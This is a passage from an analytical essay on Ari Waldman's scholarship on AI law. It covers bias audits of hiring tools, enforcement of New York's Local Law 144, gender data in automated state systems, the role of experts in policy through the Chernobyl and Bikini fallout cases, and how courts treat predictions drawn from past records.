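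His plan for testing after deployment fits the argument much better. Regulators would hire their own computer scientists and social scientists, who would be independent of the company. That takes public money, and he leaves how to design and fund such a team to later research.

Suppose hiring software screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and picks 50 from one and 25 from the other. A test of the outcomes would show that the second group's selection rate is half the first's. The company has written an impact assessment, notified the applicants, explained its decisions and had a manager sign every rejection. Waldman would say that none of these steps is evidence of fairness. He seems right, because the company could have the same paperwork if the software selected both groups at the same rate.

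An outside test would reveal the gap, but someone still has to decide whether 0.5 is a failure. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, so the tool fails. But suppose that 50 applicants in the first group and 25 in the second could do the job, and that the tool picked exactly those people. A test that compares error rates would find no errors in either group. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the company would have to accept 15 people from the second group who couldn't do the job, or turn away 19 from the first who could.

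Both tests express an idea of equality, and in this case the software can't pass both. The error test isn't obviously safer, because a company may judge who "could do the job" from old performance ratings that were biased.

Waldman names equality, nondiscrimination, dignity, privacy and human rights as the values to test for, but he doesn't rank them or set a threshold. If a statute requires only "equality", auditors and the companies that pay them will choose between these tests, and companies will have another vague law to interpret. His proposal therefore needs a legislature that is willing to set a numerical threshold.

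### New York's hiring law

New York City has tried part of this with Local Law 144. The law dates from 2021, two years after the essay, so applying Waldman's argument to it extends his view rather than reporting it. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began in July 2023.

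The law requires an independent audit, but it doesn't require the tool to pass. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a discrimination claim under another one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also largely let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may even leave out data from certain periods if the omission is disclosed.

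Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may mean that employers with worse results chose not to publish them.

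A December 2025 audit by the state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, then called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or didn't post an audit.

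Waldman's theory explains some of this. The law left a key term open, and employers decided for themselves what it meant. Companies also sell products that make compliance easier. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe weaknesses in the law's approach to data and demographic coverage, and also present their firm's software for streamlining compliance.

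But symbolic compliance ought to produce a lot of paperwork, and most of the employers in the student survey had published none. Weak enforcement explains that better. New York therefore hasn't properly tested outside audits, since employers could ignore the requirement at little risk.

Enforcement may now improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department generally, with more money and staff. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should put more audits online, but the law still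 won't set a minimum score that tools must meet.

The city's own use of AI depends more heavily on self-assessment. City & State (2026) reports that in a later review, the comptroller found that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit discriminatory uses of it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). They do not require a self-assessment or an outside test. Illinois therefore has the substantive rule that New York's law lacks, but a rejected applicant in Illinois may never see the selection rates that would show whether the employer broke it.

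## Who does he think should shape AI policy, and how should law treat prediction?

An audit tests a system that someone has already built or bought. In his more recent work, Waldman starts earlier, with the laws that determine what data goes into government systems and the experts lawmakers listen to.

### How a box on a form reaches an automated system

In *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*, Waldman (2023) describes a transgender man in Colorado, whom he calls Toby P., who suffered a debilitating injury at work. Toby's employer filled in the state's injury form and ticked "Female", which matched his sex at birth and his personnel file. The state's fraud-detection software compared the form with records pooled from other databases, which listed him as male, and denied his claim. After seven months, twenty-five phone calls and sixteen refiled forms, he still had no compensation.

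Waldman argues that law made this possible at every stage. Statutes order agencies to collect data on sex or gender, and civil servants design the forms, mostly with two boxes because that seems like common sense to them. Compacts between states and contracts between agencies then require them to share the data, and an agency that wants to join a shared system has to fit its records to the same two categories. Other laws push agencies to automate, while trade secrecy keeps outsiders from examining the software they buy. These systems misclassify mainly transgender, nonbinary and gender-nonconforming people.

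He obtained the sharing agreements through public records requests. For a companion study of state forms, *Opening the Gender Box* (2024), he sent 138 requests to forty-five states and the District of Columbia. These documents are good evidence of what agencies ask and have agreed to share, but not of how often someone loses a benefit because of a mismatch. The explanation for the Colorado denial is also Toby's inference about what the software did.

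His other opening example fits the argument less well. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who writes about design and is nonbinary, set off a body scanner at Detroit's airport because their body matched neither the machine's male pattern nor its female one. The software was clearly built for two categories, but the machine scanned their body directly and didn't need data from a state form.

*Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State* also shows that officials exercise discretion over automated systems when they design a form, negotiate a data-sharing contract or choose a product. This finding corrects the common view, which Calo and Citron share, that automation takes discretion away from agencies. It also qualifies Waldman's own earlier emphasis on engineers who turn policy into code. A caseworker may have no power to override software even though another official chose its categories years before.

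He proposes that agencies follow the principles of necessity, inclusivity and antisubordination. Antisubordination means that the rules should not deepen the disadvantage of groups that already have less power. Necessity would have helped Toby most. His records disagreed about whether he was male or female, so a third gender option on the form would not have helped him. If the form had no gender question, the software would have had nothing to compare. But an agency that collects no gender data can't check whether its software treats women or transgender people worse. It might collect the data separately for that purpose and keep it out of fraud checks.

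### Computer scientists and the makers of policy

If so much depends on forms and contracts, regulators need to know more than how the software works. Waldman develops this point in "Challenging Technology Expertise" (Boston University Law Review, 2026). According to the 2025 Privacy Law Scholars Conference (PLSC) schedule, his draft challenged the assumption that people must know how a technology works to regulate it effectively. He has since written that many of the reasons for favouring technical knowledge in policymaking are incoherent or biased towards particular values, and mostly go unstated.

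Waldman asks whether a computer science degree should give someone priority in shaping AI policy any more than selling credit default swaps should in shaping financial policy. He says the answer depends on context. A computer scientist can explain why a hiring tool ranks one applicant above another, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much error an employer may impose on applicants, or whether the employer should use software to rank them at all.

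The stronger claim that regulators can do without technical knowledge would be hard to defend. In *Working with Technologists*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2025) advise state enforcers that technologists' knowledge is essential to modern enforcement, including data privacy and AI cases. An essay from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group at George Mason University, cites a survey in which 87 percent of federal government leaders saw significant gaps in their agencies' AI resources. Yet the essay also objects that technologists have ended up leading AI policy almost everywhere. Waldman shares this complaint but distrusts markets far more than Mercatus does, which suggests that the complaint doesn't depend on his politics.

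Much of the disagreement disappears when we consider whom the technologists work for. In a 2019 essay, Waldman argued that regulators should hire their own computer scientists, alongside social scientists. But he opposes giving technologists, especially those from industry, the final say.

People outside industry can misjudge their own expertise too. For *Civil Society and the Crisis of Privacy Law*, Waldman (2025) interviewed key participants and gathered unpublished documents on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a federal bill that a House committee approved in 2022 but Congress never passed. He argues that existing law and the way Congress makes privacy policy limited what nonprofit groups thought they could offer. In his view, the groups' choices about what kind of experts to be and which proposals to bring produced a bill ill-suited to AI.

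This fits his earlier argument that familiar practices limit what lawmakers can imagine. But the bill went further than you would expect from that argument. It would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for permitted purposes, banned some discriminatory uses of data, and required large companies to assess their algorithms. Even this compromise failed, so a bolder proposal might have achieved nothing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, whose board Waldman now chairs, supported the bill, so he is criticising advocates on his own side.

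### The physicists and the sheep farmers

In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) takes a longer view of experts in government by looking at two nuclear accidents. One involved sheep in Cumbria, in northern England, and he relies heavily on the sociologist Brian Wynne's research there.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and a week later rain carried radioactive caesium onto the Cumbrian hills. On May 6 the environment secretary told Parliament that the cloud posed no risk to health in the United Kingdom. Officials then found lamb with caesium far above European limits. On June 20 the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in Cumbria and North Wales, and said the ban would last three weeks.

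Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, so the government's physicists were relying on the soil rather than on decay. Earlier tests had shown that soil locked caesium up after about a week, keeping it out of the grass. But those tests used alkaline clay, and the Cumbrian uplands have acidic, peaty soil. Caesium stays mobile in wet peat, so the grass takes it up again and the sheep keep eating it. Readings stayed level in some places and rose in others while the advisers told farmers to hold on for a few more weeks. The government lifted the last restrictions in 2012, twenty-six years after it announced the ban.

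The farmers had warned that the plan ignored their soil and how their sheep grazed. When scientists fenced in sheep for an experiment, farmers told them that penning animals used to roaming would ruin it. The scientists also recommended moving flocks down to cleaner ground, which wasn't practical. One farmer said the scientists thought "a farm is a farm and a ewe is a ewe". Many farmers already distrusted the government because they suspected it of covering up contamination from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site.

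The other accident was the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on March 1, 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission went ahead despite notices of unfavourable winds, and the bomb was twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the danger zone, whose crew had left port before the United States announced the test. All twenty-three men became ill, and one died that September. Less than three weeks after the explosion, the United States made the danger zone eight times larger.

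Waldman says that expertise is always "mediated": advice passes through institutions that change it before a decision is made. Physicists calculated the danger zone for the nuclear tests at Bikini, but military and political leaders decided whether to go ahead. An adviser may leave out doubts when a minister wants a specific date, or tailor the advice to keep being consulted. Waldman doesn't think anyone can take the politics out of a political decision, so he wants institutions to steer advice towards the public interest and governments to look beyond profit-seeking companies for experts.

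He also argues that a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people and surroundings that determine its effects, requires several kinds of expertise. The sheep ban depended on soil, rain and the habits of animals as well as on radioactivity. On AI, he would hear from labour organisers, social scientists, outside auditors and the people a system affects, as well as the engineers who build it.

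The last lesson is about indeterminacy. Calculation helps when officials face a risk, meaning that they know the possible outcomes and can estimate the odds of each. In an indeterminate situation, the outcome depends on weather, behaviour and other conditions that nobody has fully listed, so a precise estimate can hide how little the experts know. Waldman concludes that technology policy should lean strongly towards precaution, acting to prevent serious harm before the evidence is complete.

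### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

Waldman's strongest argument is the one for mixed expertise. It doesn't depend on all opinions being equally good, a view he firmly rejects. He says that setting a danger zone for a bomb test requires nuclear physics as well as other knowledge. His own essay shows the need for physics, because it contains two errors that a physicist would probably have caught. It gives a half-life of about 20 days for caesium in soil, which can't describe radioactive decay, and puts strontium-90's half-life at nearly twenty years when it is about 29.

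But the farmers were useful because they had worked that land for generations, not simply because the ban affected them. Most people scored by a benefits algorithm know what it did to them but not how it treats everyone else. Their testimony can reveal a fault, as Toby's did, but an investigator still has to find out how common it is. Waldman says that politics must sort legitimate claims to a role in policymaking from illegitimate ones, but he gives no test for doing so.

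The sheep case supports his distrust of numbers less well. The physicists used measurements from the wrong soil, and measurements from the right soil would have exposed the mistake. His preferred remedy for biased software also depends on counting errors and selection rates. He could say that a bad score is enough to reject a system but a good score is never enough to approve it, because the test may have missed something. That rule would be reasonable but narrower than a general warning against quantification.

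The case for precaution is stronger for Bikini than for Cumbria. At Bikini, a larger danger zone and an earlier warning would have required little and might have saved a life. In Cumbria, the government was slow to act but did take a precaution by banning the sale of contaminated sheep, and the farmers bore much of the cost. However, it did not tell them that nobody knew how long the ban would last. Waldman thinks that admitting this uncertainty might have let them adapt before their industry was devastated. That is plausible, but it is an argument for candour, which is compatible with either a strict or a lenient policy.

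AI has too many uses for a single answer. If a state wants to use software to cut disabled people's hours of care, it can keep sending nurses while someone tests the program, so waiting does little harm and a mistake could be terrible. If a hospital has a tool that finds tumours its doctors miss, delaying its use may lead to deaths. Developers can withdraw some software within hours, which nobody could do with the fallout, but a person wrongly denied parole doesn't get those months back when the software improves. Waldman chose his two accidents because experts had failed, so a legislature can't learn from them how often the benefits of precaution outweigh its harms. He presents the essay as an initial attempt, and its evidence suits that aim better than it supports a general presumption of "abundant precaution".

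### The case for leaving the law alone

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, starts from the same ignorance about the future but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have set off a familiar cycle of wonder, fear and legislation. Lawmakers can't gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write good rules early, so they guess. Their rules may lock in early designs and discourage experiments, and agencies find them slow and difficult to update.

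Dickinson also expects large companies to shape the rules, because the harm from a bad rule is spread thinly across the public, while a big company has a lot at stake and can afford to lobby. New competitors then have to comply with rules that suit the incumbents. He would rely mainly on existing general law, such as liability for injuries, contract and criminal law, and let judges adapt it case by case. He accepts new law but wants it to be "rare, modest, and general".

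Waldman can hardly dismiss the point about incumbents, because his own research describes companies turning privacy law into routines they control. Those routines may burden a small firm without a privacy office more than they burden Google. Both men expect industry to shape regulation in its favor, but they disagree about what protection the public has left if legislators hold back.

Courts are poorly suited to addressing many of the harms that worry Waldman. To sue, someone has to know about the injury, trace it to the software and be able to afford a lawsuit. Judges can also defer to a company's paperwork, as they did in employment discrimination cases. And compensation comes only after the harm, as it would have for the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew after the fallout.

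Dickinson's history is selective too. His examples include comic books and elevators, and the old fears about them look foolish now. If he had begun with asbestos or leaded petrol, waiting to regulate would look much worse. It seems sensible to require testing before use where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and to rely more on general law elsewhere. Dickinson's argument is also a good reason to base such requirements on outcomes, since a rule against denying benefits to eligible people can still apply after the software changes.

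### Prediction before AI

Companies often promote AI as a tool for predicting who will repay a loan, commit fraud or be arrested again. Waldman takes up this subject in "The Law of Prediction", which UC Irvine lists as forthcoming in the Florida Law Review in 2027. Whatever he argues there, lawmakers have earlier practice to draw on, because courts used people's past records to draw conclusions about them long before they had software to help.

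In American federal trials, for example, the rules of evidence generally bar a prosecutor from using a defendant's old burglaries to argue that he is the sort of person who burgles houses and therefore probably committed this one. The court is judging a past event, but the reasoning is the same as in a forecast. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that such evidence is excluded because jurors may give it too much weight and convict a man for his record, not because it is irrelevant.

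The rule has limits. A prosecutor may use the same burglaries for another purpose, such as showing that an unusual method identifies the defendant. In 1994 Congress made exceptions for sexual assault and child molestation cases, where jurors may consider similar past offences. After a conviction, a judge can consider the defendant's record when choosing the sentence. The law's treatment of predictions from the past therefore depends on what the decision is for and how much harm an unfair inference could do.

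If 10 in 100 people with a conviction reoffend within a year, and 2 in 100 people without one commit an offence, a program that uses criminal records will predict better than one that ignores them. But 90 of the 100 people with a record won't reoffend that year, and greater accuracy about the group doesn't show that it is fair to detain any of them. Under evidence law, information can be useful and still be unfair to use.

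Software makes that judgement easier to miss. A defence lawyer can object when a prosecutor mentions an old burglary, but a risk score may combine the burglary with dozens of other facts into one number. To apply the old caution, judges would need to know what went into the score, and legislators would have to decide which records each kind of decision may use. An engineer can tell them how much accuracy they would lose by leaving out a record, but not whether that loss is acceptable.
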